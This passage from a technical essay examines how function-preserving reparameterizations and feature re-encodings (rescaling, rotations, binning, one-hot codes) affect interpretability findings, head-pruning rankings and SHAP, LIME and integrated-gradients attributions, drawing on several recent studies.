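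ReLU units also allow rescaling, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for every positive $c$. If larger incoming weights raise a unit's activation from 2 to 20, lowering its outgoing weight from 6 to 0.6 keeps its contribution to the output at 12. In Stevens's terms, each unit's activation is measured on a ratio scale with its own arbitrary unit of measurement. We can meaningfully say that a unit is twice as active for one picture as for another, but not that it is more active than its neighbour.

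A tanh unit allows a change of sign instead, since $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$. Negating its incoming weights and bias negates its activation, and negating its outgoing weights cancels the effect. ReLU units don't allow this, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(3)$ is 3 while $\mathrm{ReLU}(-3)$ is 0, and no outgoing weight can turn 0 back into 3.

Transformers have further symmetries. Their attention heads move information between words. For each word, a head computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key. The dot product of one word's query with another word's key is a score that determines how much information flows between them. With query $(2,1)$ and key $(3,4)$, the score is $2\cdot 3 + 1\cdot 4 = 10$. If we multiply the query weights by 10 and divide the key weights by 10, the lists become $(20,10)$ and $(0.3,0.4)$, and the score is still 10.

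The last case is the residual stream, the list of numbers for each word that every layer of a transformer reads and adds to. Many transformers use RMSNorm, which divides this list by the root mean square of its entries. Rotating the list, for example from $(3,4)$ to $(5,0)$, does not change its root mean square. So once we fold any separate scaling of the entries into the neighbouring weights, we can rotate the whole residual stream and adjust those weights to keep the network's output the same.

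An older method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average entry, which removes the part of the list that lies along the direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$. This leaves $(-0.5, 0.5)$ from $(3,4)$ and $(2.5,-2.5)$ from $(5,0)$, so the rotation changes how much of the signal is lost. A rotation preserves the function only if it keeps the direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$ fixed. For a list of two entries, the only change this allows is swapping them. Longer lists allow more rotations, but always fewer than RMSNorm does.

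| Change to the network | Where it works | A statement that can become false | A statement that stays true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renumber the hidden units | Units of one type in the same layer | Unit 7 detects ears | Some unit detects ears |
| Rescale a unit | ReLU | This unit is more active than that one | This unit is twice as active for one picture as for another |
| Flip a unit's sign | tanh | This unit is positive for cats | This unit has opposite signs for cats and dogs |
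| Scale queries up and keys down | Attention heads | This head has large query weights | This head moves information mainly from the subject |
| Rotate the residual stream | RMSNorm | The third entry is the largest | These two words have similar activations |
| Rotate it around $(1,1,\dots,1)$ | LayerNorm | The third entry is the largest | The average entry is positive |

### Rankings that depend on how the weights are written

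An engineer who wants a smaller network might delete the attention heads whose weights have the smallest gradients, assuming that these heads matter least. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim shows that such a ranking partly reflects how the weights happen to be written. Multiplying a head's query weights by $c$ divides their gradient by $c$, and dividing its key weights by $c$ multiplies theirs by $c$. If the squared lengths of the key and query gradients were originally $a$ and $b$, the head's combined score $S$ is now given by

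$$S^2 = a\,c^2 + \frac{b}{c^2}.$$

As $c$ varies, the squared score has a minimum but no maximum. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1 for one head and both 4 for another. With $c=1$, the squared scores are 2 and 8, so the second head ranks higher. Choosing $c=3$ for the first head raises its squared score to about 9.1 and reverses the order without changing any output. Since each head has its own $c$, every ranking of the heads is possible for the same function, provided none of the gradients involved is zero. Kim proves this and uses the proof to reverse the ranking of 12 heads in DistilBERT, a small language model.

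Kim also audits how much this matters in practice. Kim first rewrites the weights and checks that the outputs match the original's up to rounding error. If they don't, the audit stops, since any later difference might come from a change in the function. Otherwise Kim compares the two rankings, then the decisions that follow from them, and finally repeats the comparison with a score designed to be unaffected by the rewriting.

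In 66 audits of single layers in text classifiers, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after was one third. This is close to chance, since two random sets of three heads from a layer of 12 overlap by a quarter on average. The classifiers' predictions did not change in any audit.

The effect on accuracy was largest for ELECTRA, which classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Kim deleted the 22 lowest-scoring heads, about 15% of the total, using scores from either the original or the rewritten weights. The two lists shared 18 heads. Accuracy was 50.92%, about what guessing would give, after deleting the heads on the original list, but 94.84% after deleting those on the other. The original list included every head in the last layer, while the other omitted two of them.

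Kim used severe rescaling factors in this case, from 0.125 to 10. The public models in the study needed factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 to make their paired weights equal in size. In separate tests on DistilBERT, the average top-three overlap was 0.787 with factors between 0.5 and 2, and 0.512 with severe ones. A ranking computed from a freshly trained model is therefore probably less arbitrary than the headline results suggest. But compression software often rescales or rotates weights before pruning, and on one task even the milder factors changed the accuracy after pruning by 17.89 percentage points.

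Kim proposes three scores that pass the audit. The first multiplies the size of the weights by the size of their gradient, so that $c$ cancels, as units do in gradient times input. The second rescales each pair of weight tables to equal size before scoring them, which fixes the choice of scale instead of removing it. The third deletes each head's output and measures how much the model's output changes. In all 66 audits, each score ranked the same three heads highest before and after rewriting.

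The first two scores are guaranteed to stay the same only under rescaling. Kim derives a score for pairs of weight matrices whose hidden axes can be mixed by any invertible matrix, and no such mixing changes this score. It applies to the pair as a whole and doesn't rank the individual axes, which is reasonable because mixing can replace those axes with others.

### Counting directions after a rotation

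Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, examines how rotations affect parallel analysis, a common statistical procedure for estimating how many directions in a dataset carry real structure. The data might be a table with one row for each word of a text and one column for each hidden axis. Parallel analysis repeatedly shuffles each column separately, which keeps the column's values but breaks the links between columns. It then counts how many of the real table's main directions, starting from the largest, have more variance than the corresponding directions in most of the shuffled tables.

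Suppose the activations vary along a single direction. If this is the first axis, only one column varies, and shuffling it leaves its variance unchanged, so the real table has no more variance along that direction than the shuffled ones and the count is 0. Now apply a rotation, one that even LayerNorm permits, so that the same direction becomes $(\tfrac23, \tfrac23, -\tfrac13)$. Three columns now vary together, with $\tfrac49$, $\tfrac49$ and $\tfrac19$ of the variance. Shuffling breaks the link between them and spreads the variance over more than one direction. The real table then has more variance along its main direction than the shuffled ones do, and the count is 1. Karasan proves that this happens whenever the table has enough rows (at least 40 at the usual 5% threshold).

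The experiments used five language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and three collections of questions. The count fed into a score meant to show whether a passage contained the evidence for an answer. Karasan rotated each model in five ways, which made 75 comparisons, and checked on sample prompts that the models still produced the same text. In the median comparison, the count changed for 79% of the passages and the yes-or-no decision changed for 26%. The changes in the count were usually small, with a median of 2 from a typical value of 39, but they were enough to affect many decisions.

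Shuffling is random, so some of these changes might have been due to chance. Karasan therefore repeated the analysis with a new random seed and no rotation, using the four models that have RMSNorm. The median share of counts that changed was 6%, and none of 1,200 decisions changed. The scoring procedure also rescaled every column before shuffling, and this rescaling depends on the axes too. When Karasan left out the rescaling, a rotation could not affect the variances of the real table's main directions, but 1,141 of 1,200 counts still changed, so the shuffled tables must have caused these changes.

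A cleverer way of shuffling would not solve the problem. Karasan proves that no procedure that works from the table alone can do all three of the following:

- keep the distribution of values in every column;
- rotate its results whenever the data rotate;
- change the covariances between columns, which is the purpose of shuffling.

A procedure with the first two properties must preserve the distribution of values along every direction, because a rotation can turn any direction into a column. Together, these distributions determine the full set of points, so the procedure can only reorder the original rows. The proof works only if all rotations are available, so it covers RMSNorm but not LayerNorm.

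Karasan also tested two scores built from lengths and angles, which rotations preserve. Rotation changed these scores by no more than rounding error, and they distinguished the two kinds of passage about as well as the original score. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their medians were 0.697 and 0.712, compared with 0.703 for the original. The probability that the model gave to the answer scored 0.689, so none of these internal measurements added much on this task.

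Karasan requires a statistic to be invariant if someone interprets it as a property of the input-output function. Someone who wants to describe the mechanism can require the same invariance for a different reason, if they accept that rotating the residual stream doesn't change the mechanism's steps.

### Looking for natural units

If a network's activations had natural units, an explanation could refer to them whatever axes the weights were written in. Some researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would find these units. Rotating the activations and an autoencoder's weights together changes neither the autoencoder's errors nor its feature activations, so it can describe the residual stream equally well in any rotated axes. However, its features do depend on how many of them the researcher allows.

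Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be broken down further. Their example is a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, so only one is active. Training favours the second solution because it rewards having few active features, even though "blue square" can be broken down into "blue" and "square".

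To test for completeness, Leask and colleagues moved features from an autoencoder with 1,536 features into one with 768 that described the same layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Some of the added features improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, so it had missed information. For example, it had nothing similar to the larger autoencoder's feature for the phrase "make sure".

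They then trained a second autoencoder to break down the 49,152 features of another autoencoder. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. The breakdowns accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the features' directions, but they show that many features are not elementary.

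Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying autoencoders of several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. The claim that a model has a feature for Einstein is then incomplete until we say which autoencoder was used.

### Where a change of coordinates stops

Few people would object to treating a renumbering of units as a change of notation. Rotations are more contentious, because nonlinear functions can single out some axes. A pair of ReLU units turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. If we first rotate the input by 45 degrees, it becomes approximately $(1.41, 0)$, which the ReLUs leave unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$ instead of $(1,0)$. The choice of axes therefore affects what a ReLU layer computes, unlike the choice of axes in a residual stream with RMSNorm.

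Mixing the hidden axes of a tidy network would turn its units' pictures into patchworks, but this probably doesn't explain why the trained network looks disorganized in the skull pictures. Kumar and colleagues used networks whose units apply functions such as sines and Gaussians, which generally rule out rotating the axes. They did rewrite the evolved network to fit a standard layered design by adding units that pass values along unchanged, and they regard the result as the same computation.

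A network with spare units can be changed in more ways than a change of axes and still compute the same function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* lists several such changes, including splitting a unit into copies and adding a group of units whose effects cancel. The paper describes each network by a table of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs. Rotating the activations can't change this table, yet two networks that computed exactly the same function had nearly uncorrelated tables. The extra units caused much of the difference. Choosing the version of the network with the smallest weights removes those units and, under certain conditions, leaves only one possible table.

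Removing redundant units does not always settle what the mechanism is, however. The same paper notes that two networks of the smallest possible size can compute one function without being related by renumbering, rescaling or sign flips. A simple example is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2) \;=\; \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2).$$

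The two sides are equal because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$ and the inputs to the three units on the left sum to zero. For the input $(1,2)$, the units on the left output 1, 2 and 0, and those on the right output 0, 0 and 3. Deleting the third unit has no effect on the left-hand network's output for this input, but reduces the right-hand network's output from 3 to 0. An engineer who plans to delete units would call these different mechanisms. A mathematician might call them the same, on the grounds that both networks add up $|x_1|$, $|x_2|$ and $|x_1+x_2|$ and halve the total.

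One way to settle such cases is to match the parts of a network with the steps of an algorithm, and require that changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching step. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts this as an account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. But with complicated enough matches, a network can count as implementing an algorithm that many people feel it does not really use. The paper accepts these cases as implementations but argues that not all of them make good explanations, since a good explanation also has to suit the goals and background of the people who use it.

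The problem arises even for a single network with fixed weights. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines small networks trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It finds many parts of a network that each compute XOR perfectly on their own, and several valid interpretations of each part. The paper counts two explanations as conflicting if they give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different subspaces of the network's activations. Rotating the residual stream also moves an algorithm to a different subspace, but it moves the rest of the network with it, so it creates no conflict about which part runs the algorithm.

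An explanation's level of detail also matters. The most detailed explanation is a record of every number the network computes for an input. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that such a record is always available and amounts to a proof that the network gives that output, but is rarely illuminating. The record also changes whenever someone rescales a ReLU unit. Sun and Toneva found that defining when algorithms are the same without choosing a level of detail leads to absurd results, so they include that choice in their definition. They also ignore linear changes of axes when comparing activations, treating those changes as notation from the start.

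He and colleagues show how much can depend on such choices. To find out which parts of a network carry an answer, they replaced the activations of a set of parts with those from a different input and recorded how often the output changed to match. They then looked for the smallest set that succeeded more often than a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 90%, among 30 recurrent networks with perfect accuracy, the smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Among five language models that differed only in their training seed, some needed two attention heads and others three at a threshold of 95%. One model went from two heads to three and back again during the second half of its training. A change in the number of heads need not mean that the model has adopted a different mechanism, because a set can pass the threshold when its success rate rises only slightly,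 from 94.9% to 95.1%.

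## Which re-encodings are only a change of notation?

Everyone in this debate accepts that an attribution should not depend on whether temperature is recorded in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but they disagree about how far to extend this principle. Affine scale invariance covers changes of unit and zero point, Sprumont's ordinality covers every increasing transformation, and the input invariance of Kindermans and colleagues covers any change to the input that the model cancels out.

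Experiments on the question often run together three changes that have different effects. Suppose a bank's credit model uses an applicant's age in years.

| What the bank does | Can it recover the original age? | Does every applicant keep the same score? |
|---|---|---|
| Records age in months and converts the model to match | Yes | Yes |
| Replaces age with "under 50" or "50 and over" | No | Only if the model treats everyone in a group alike |
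| Records age in months and trains a new model | Yes | Usually not |

Recording age in months and converting the model to match is an admissible transformation in the sense of measurement theory, but grouping ages into ranges (binning) or retraining the model is not. If $f$ is the original model and $T$ is the recoding, the converted model is $f\circ T^{-1}$, so $T$ must have an inverse. Binning has none. If $f$ gives different scores to applicants aged 30 and 49 who are otherwise identical, no model that sees only "under 50" can reproduce both scores. Retraining on the recoded data usually produces a function other than $f\circ T^{-1}$, even if the recoding loses no information.

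### Reversible recodings of a fixed model

For conditional-expectation Shapley, the theorem of Amoukou and colleagues covers smooth reversible recodings. Write $U$ for the recoded features and $\tilde f$ for the converted model. They prove that

$$E\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big] = E\big[\tilde f(U)\mid U_S = u_S\big]$$

for every set $S$ of features. Stretching an axis spreads the data more thinly along it, but the change-of-variables formula compensates exactly. Every average in the Shapley formula stays the same, and so do the attributions. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* contains an earlier result for importance over a whole population, which holds for any reversible recoding, smooth or not.

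Programmers have to choose numbers to represent categories. *Comparative Study on the Performance of Categorical Variable Encoders* (2024) uses the seasons as an example. An ordinal code numbers them from 1 to 4, while a one-hot code gives each season its own column, which contains 1 for that season and 0 for the others. The paper proves that a linear layer applied to the one-hot code can reproduce the output of a linear layer applied to any other code. If the original layer multiplies the season's number by 2, the one-hot version needs the weights 2, 4, 6 and 8. A programmer can therefore switch to a one-hot code without changing the network's output for any season.

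However, the one-hot network also accepts inputs that represent no season, such as those with a 1 in two columns, and some attribution methods use these inputs. Suppose the carpet shop charges 3 dollars per square metre for red carpets and 5 for blue ones. The baseline is a red carpet of 2 square metres, which costs 6 dollars, and the input is a blue carpet of 4 square metres, which costs 20. With colour as a single feature, baseline Shapley attributes 8 dollars to the area and 6 to the colour.

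Red and blue can instead have a column each, $z_r$ and $z_b$. If the network computes the rate as $3z_r + 5z_b$, the area still receives 8 dollars. If a second network does the same but returns a price of zero for any carpet that is both colours or neither, the area receives 5.33. Both networks return the right price for every real carpet, but baseline Shapley switches the columns one at a time and so uses the prices of impossible carpets. Switching the two columns together, as Amoukou and colleagues recommend, gives 8 for area and 6 for colour in both networks. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) also recommends grouping the columns, with methods based on the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups.

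Grouping a feature's columns can change the explanation on real data. Amoukou and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on four categorical features from a US census dataset. Education looked important when they added up the attributions of its columns and unimportant when they treated the columns as a group. The choice changed the ranking of the features for 10% of 5,000 people.

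### Which zeros and units are real?

*What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) points out that domain knowledge and calibration standards determine which transformations are admissible in physical measurement, while in machine learning the admissible transformations usually remain implicit. To make them explicit, we have to ask what each number measures.

A pixel value of 0 usually stands for black, so the zero point is not arbitrary, while the choice of 1 or 255 for white is a convention. It is harder to say whether the spacing of the values in between is also a convention. Most image files store brightness on a curved scale, where the value halfway between black and white stands for only about a fifth of white's light. Equal steps on this scale look roughly equal to people but are unequal changes in the amount of light. Converting the file to amounts of light would bend the path that integrated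 gradients follows, and which path is right depends on whether the user cares about steps in perceived brightness or in light.

The unit and zero point of the Celsius scale are conventions, and Sundararajan and Najmi use this example to argue that neither should affect an attribution. Water does freeze at 0°C, which could matter to a model that predicts icy roads. That makes the freezing point a reasonable baseline, but it does not give the number 0 any special role.

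Age has a real zero and a conventional unit, but a bank could record the year of birth instead. Suppose a model adds 0.1 points per year of age. For someone who turns 30 in 2026, gradient times input gives 3 if the bank records the age and −199.6 if it records the birth year, 1996. The real zero isn't much use as a baseline either, because no loan applicant is close to age zero.

A code for ethnicity normally has no meaningful order, unit or zero. Target encoding, which *Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes* (2022) describes, replaces each category with the average outcome for people in it. These numbers are meaningful, but the encoding may not be reversible, because two ethnic groups with the same average repayment rate would receive the same number. The model could then no longer distinguish them by this feature.

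### What binning does to an explanation

*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical bank that refuses a loan to Ann, who is 30. The other three people in the data are 40, 50 and 40. To make her age look less important, the bank bins the ages into "under 50" and "50 and over" before computing the explanation.

For example, suppose a model adds 0.1 points per year of age. Ann is 30 and the average age is 40, so her age lowers her score by 1 point compared with the average. If the bank replaces each age with the median of its bin, Ann's age becomes 40 and the average becomes 42.5, so her age lowers her score by only 0.25 points. Both calculations are correct, but the second explains the score of a 40-year-old rather than Ann's.

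Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, proves a general version of this for KernelSHAP, a standard way to estimate Shapley values for any model. KernelSHAP fills in missing features from a set $B$ of background cases, without conditioning on the other features. If $q$ replaces each age with a value that represents its bin, then

$$\mathrm{KernelSHAP}(f\circ q,\; x,\; B) = \mathrm{KernelSHAP}(f,\; q(x),\; q(B)).$$

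Binning ages before they reach a fixed model has the same effect as changing everyone's age in the data. If the attributions change, they change because the data are different, so this is not evidence that KernelSHAP depends on notation.

This affects how we should interpret the best-known example from Hwang and colleagues. For one person in census data from Virginia, age was the most important feature, with a weight of 0.99. When they grouped ages into 12 ranges of equal width but kept the same model, the weight of age fell to 0.37 and it ranked fifth. In data on public health insurance, they also merged White and Black people into one category, which brought the importance of race close to zero. A merged category cannot record any difference between the two groups, so we should expect a low attribution.

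### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Patel found much more stable rankings. Patel trained a random forest to predict whether a person's income exceeded $50,000, then froze it and binned the ages in six ways. For each binning, Patel explained the same 120 predictions using KernelSHAP and LIME. LIME creates many randomly changed versions of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

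Both methods use random sampling, so their results vary even when nothing else changes. Patel therefore divided the typical change in age's attribution after binning by its typical change between reruns on the original data.

| Age bins | KernelSHAP: change relative to reruns | LIME: change relative to reruns | Predictions that switched class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
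| 5 of equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 10 of equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3 with equal numbers of people | 17.0 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| 5 with equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% |
| 10 with equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |

Binning barely changed the order of the features. The median rank correlation between the original and binned explanations was at least 0.979 for both methods, and the top three features were typically the same. Rerunning LIME on the original data changed its rankings more than binning did, with a median correlation of 0.944 between runs, compared with at least 0.986 after binning. Patel used the same random changes before and after binning and different ones for the reruns, so the comparison shows only that binning affected LIME's rankings less than random sampling did, not that binning had no effect.

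Patel could not determine why KernelSHAP responded more strongly. Shapley values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, so any change in the prediction must appear in them, while LIME's linear model can absorb it in its constant term. LIME's straight-line fit may also hide the steps that binning creates. By default, LIME sorts numerical features into quartiles, so Patel turned this setting off to keep LIME from binning the original ages too. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) notes that sorting features into quartiles removes LIME's obvious link with the model's gradient.

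The 2025 and 2026 results differ partly because the experiments had different designs. The drop from first to fifth place concerns one person chosen as an illustration, while Patel reports medians over 120 people. Hwang and colleagues trained a new model for each encoding in their main sensitivity tests, while Patel kept one model throughout. Hwang and colleagues' attack experiments are harder to classify because they say in one place that the model stayed fixed and in another that they always trained it on the transformed feature.

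Patel also counted ranks differently from Hwang and colleagues. Patel gave each of 12 features a single attribution. Hwang and colleagues report that age moved by as many as 20 places in a dataset with only eight features, which is possible only if they ranked the columns of categorical features separately. For race, they added up the columns' attributions, which Amoukou and colleagues warn against. Merging two categories removes a column, which alone could change the total.

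The two studies agree that the size of an attribution can change considerably. With three bins of equal width, the change in age's KernelSHAP value was typically about 5% of the total attribution, and age's rank changed for 80% of people. Someone who reads only the top three features would probably not notice, but the answer to how much age mattered could be different.

### Training again on the recoded data

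A reversible recoding can change what a network learns. Suppose a feature enters the network as $\tilde x = cx$ with weight $\tilde w$, so its effective weight on the original scale is $w = c\tilde w$. Plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ and training error $L$ changes $\tilde w$ by $-\eta\,\partial L/\partial\tilde w$, which changes the effective weight by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\, c^2\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

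Recording savings in thousands of dollars instead of dollars makes $c = 0.001$, so the network learns this weight a million times more slowly. Other training methods can reduce the effect. An ordinary decision tree mostly avoids it because its splits depend on the order of the values, which a change of units preserves.

In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) tested common encodings on simulated data, where they knew each feature's true effect. They left numerical features unscaled, divided them by their largest absolute value, or rescaled them to mean zero and standard deviation one. For categorical features, they compared four encodings, including ordinal and one-hot. They trained networks on data with 12 equally strong features, repeated each setting 200 times, and measured the correlation between the attributions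 and the true effects.

Most methods did well when the numerical features had a mean of zero. With the other two scalings, methods that compare the input with zero became less accurate and less consistent, especially for nonlinear effects. Ordinal codes caused similar problems. Using each feature's average as the baseline largely corrected these problems for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Since only the baseline had changed, the poor results must have come mainly from what zero represented rather than from what the networks had learned.

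These simulations left out interactions and correlated features, so they cover the cases where attribution is easiest. The correlation does not change when a constant is added to a feature's attributions, so it misses some effects of changing the baseline. The true effects describe the process that generated the data, which a network may have learned imperfectly.

Patel also trained a second forest on binned data and explained 60 of its predictions. KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed about twice as much as when Patel applied the same kind of binning to the fixed model. The new model and the binned ages both contributed to this, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

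Attributions vary even without any recoding. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeatedly retrained models on the same data and, separately, reran SHAP on the same model with new samples of background cases. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on datasets of 392 and 988 people, while rerunning SHAP caused more on two datasets of about 45,000 people. In one test on loan data, two runs disagreed about a person's most important feature 42.9% of the time. A study that bins a feature, retrains the model and finds a new ranking therefore needs to show that retraining on the original data would have changed the ranking less.

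### When every recorded value is unique

Binning makes different people look the same, but recording data too precisely also causes problems. Suppose a bank starts recording ages to the day and the model rounds them back to years, so no score changes. Conditional-expectation Shapley averages the model's scores over people who match the applicant on the features known so far, and there may now be nobody else of exactly the same age. If so, the applicant is the only match once age is known, and age gets all of the difference that earlier features in the order left unexplained.

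If the values of all the features are unique, the attributions become equal, and each of the $n$ features receives

$$\phi_i = \frac{f(x) - E[f(X)]}{n}.$$

Sundararajan and Najmi found this with a linear model that predicts diabetes progression from ten features of 442 patients. The model uses only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features received the same attribution. For a patient whose prediction is 50 points above average, each feature would receive 5 points, including sex, which the model ignores.

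This is consistent with the theorem about reversible recodings, because the noisy values contain information that the original values did not. The model barely uses that information, but the method uses it to match patients. Baseline Shapley avoids this problem because it does not need matches.

Counting nearby values as matches helps, but Sundararajan and Najmi got different attributions when the limit was 0.1 standard deviations than when it was 0.2. Amoukou and colleagues instead use ten bins and train the model on the binned data, so that the model and the explanation use the same information. Binning often reduces accuracy only slightly. In a comparison they cite, a forest ranked a random spam message and a random ordinary one in the wrong order about 1% of the time without binning, 2% with ten bins per feature, and 14% with two.

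### Does the encoding belong to the system?

One reply to these problems is that a bank doesn't use a model on its own. It uses a system that takes an application form, encodes the answers and passes them to a model $g$. The function to explain is then

$$F(x) = g(T(x)),$$

where $x$ contains the answers on the form and $T$ is the encoding. Hwang and colleagues took this approach in their 2026 study. It prevents SHAP from constructing an applicant with two occupations, and gives occupation one attribution instead of one per column.

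The reply is convincing when the bank bins ages before scoring applicants. The system then treats Ann exactly like an otherwise identical 49-year-old, and a faithful explanation should reflect that. The reply also gives a reason to reject bins that the bank adds only for the explanation, because the explanation then describes a system that nobody uses.

Including the bank's own encoding in the system works less well for methods that need gradients. When age is binned, the score is flat within each bin and jumps at the boundaries, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and numerical estimates of integrated gradients can miss the jumps. The answers on the form are also already encoded, just as an image can arrive on a scale of stored brightness or of light intensity. Including the bank's encoding does not determine which scale to use for the straight path in integrated gradients.

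### Choosing a code to hide a feature

Hwang and colleagues (2025) treat the choice of encoding as a way to deceive an auditor. In their scenario, a company gives the auditor a model and data that it has already encoded. The company searches for age bins that push age as far down the SHAP ranking as possible, while the explanations still add up to the original decision for most people. The search tried 300 sets of boundaries and usually hid age better than equal-width bins did.

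The deception was detectable because some explanations pointed to the wrong decision. With two bins on the income data, the explanation supported the original decision for 88.6% of people. With seven bins, the figure was 94.6%. Merging racial categories was harder to detect, since at least 98% of explanations still matched the original decision.

An auditor could do better by comparing each person's exact score from the audited version with their score from the deployed system. A reversible recoding leaves every score unchanged, so any difference beyond rounding error would show that the company had changed more than the notation. Comparing only overall performance can miss such a change. In Patel's experiment, binning lowered the probability that the forest ranked a random high earner above a random low earner from 0.914 to 0.910 at worst, while most people's attributions changed by more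 than KernelSHAP's noise.

Even when we compare only scores, integrated gradients can give different results after a feature is re-encoded. Suppose the carpet shop records area as a number $u$ with $x_1 = u^{99}$, so that 4 square metres becomes about 1.014. Every price stays the same, but the model is now $u^{99}x_2$. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes 99% of the 12 dollars to the carpet's size and only 12 cents to the rate, while baseline Shapley still gives 6 dollars to each. An auditor who uses integrated gradients therefore has to specify each feature's scale in advance, as well as check the scores.

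A low attribution for race can be accurate and still give false reassurance. If a company combines White and Black people into one category when it trains and deploys a model, the race feature cannot distinguish them, but the model might still treat them differently through postcode or another related feature. Ruling that out requires comparing the model's decisions for the two groups, using the original racial categories.

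### What would settle the disagreement

An experiment could separate the effects of information loss and retraining by explaining predictions for the same people after a reversible recoding and after a lossy one, each with a fixed model and a retrained one. It would also need to rerun the explanation method and retrain the model on the original data, to measure how much attributions vary without a recoding. If the model is fixed, each feature is recoded reversibly on its own, and the random draws are the same, KernelSHAP's attributions should match the originals to within rounding error. A mismatch would mean a fault in the software or the conversion.

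Patel suggests narrowing the region around the input from which LIME takes its evidence. If LIME's straight line is hiding the steps between bins, the effect of binning should appear once the region is narrower than a bin, but if random noise is hiding the effect, it should stay hidden. Patel also proposes testing more datasets and other kinds of model, and asking people whether the changed attributions would alter their decisions.

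Whether retraining counts as only a change of notation depends on what the explanation is for. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* treats models trained by the same procedure as equally valid versions of one measurement if they differ only in ways that predictive performance does not determine. Someone using models to study how age affects income could reasonably require an attribution to stay the same after retraining. But someone who was refused a loan needs an explanation of the model used to refuse it, and a different model's attributions cannot show whether that explanation is right.

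## Is invariance enough, and who chooses the transformations?

Suppose a bank explains each credit score by dividing the change from the baseline equally among all $n$ features:

$$\phi_i = \frac{f(x) - f(x')}{n} .$$

If the bank carries the baseline over to the new encoding, this rule gives the same list under every re-encoding that keeps the number of features the same, including those that mix features and so change the attributions of integrated gradients and baseline Shapley. It also gives the same list for any two networks that compute the same function, and it satisfies five of the six axioms of Sundararajan and colleagues. It violates only dummy, because a feature the model ignores receives as much as any other, so nobody could use the rule to find out which features a model relies on. For the 12-dollar carpet it returns 6 and 6, just as integrated gradients does.

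Invariance is therefore easy to achieve and, like meaningfulness, is at best a necessary condition for faithfulness. A faithful method must also give different answers when the relevant facts about the model differ.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) turns this complaint into a definition. Suppose a user knows that a model belongs to some set of functions and sees its output for one input. An explanation is trivial if it rules out none of the functions in that set that could have given that output. Highlighting the largest input value is trivial, because it ignores the model. Repeating the model's output is also trivial, although it depends on the model and is always correct.

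Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if the functions consistent with it are, as a group, less able to fit random labels than the original set of functions. For example, decision trees of depth three have a gradient of zero almost everywhere. A zero gradient is not a trivial explanation, because it rules out trees that split exactly at the input, but it is not informative, because the remaining trees can fit random labels about as well as the original set.

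How much an explanation reveals depends on what the user already knows. The gradient and the output together determine a linear function. If the function may also have tiny, steep ripples, like the one that turned the gradient $(1,1)$ into $(11,-9)$, the gradient is no longer informative. SHAP values are informative for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general. Günther and colleagues also prove that counterfactual explanations, which give the user an input that would have received a different decision, are uninformative about differentiable functions in general. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves a similar result for continuous functions when the explanation comes without a stability guarantee.

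This standard is demanding because it measures what an explanation reveals about other inputs. The gradient still correctly describes how the model responds to a tiny change in the input being explained. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers also disclose how simple or robust the model is, or state a region in which the explanation holds.

### Randomizing the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) begins by observing that every explanation method has some invariances. If one of them is incompatible with the user's task, the user should reject the method. Someone debugging a network, for example, needs an explanation that changes when the network's learned weights change.

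"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. Unlike rescaling a ReLU unit, which leaves the network's function unchanged, this procedure destroys what the network has learned. The experiments used Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller networks for images of handwritten digits and clothing. The table compares the results with those of the uniform constant-shift test.

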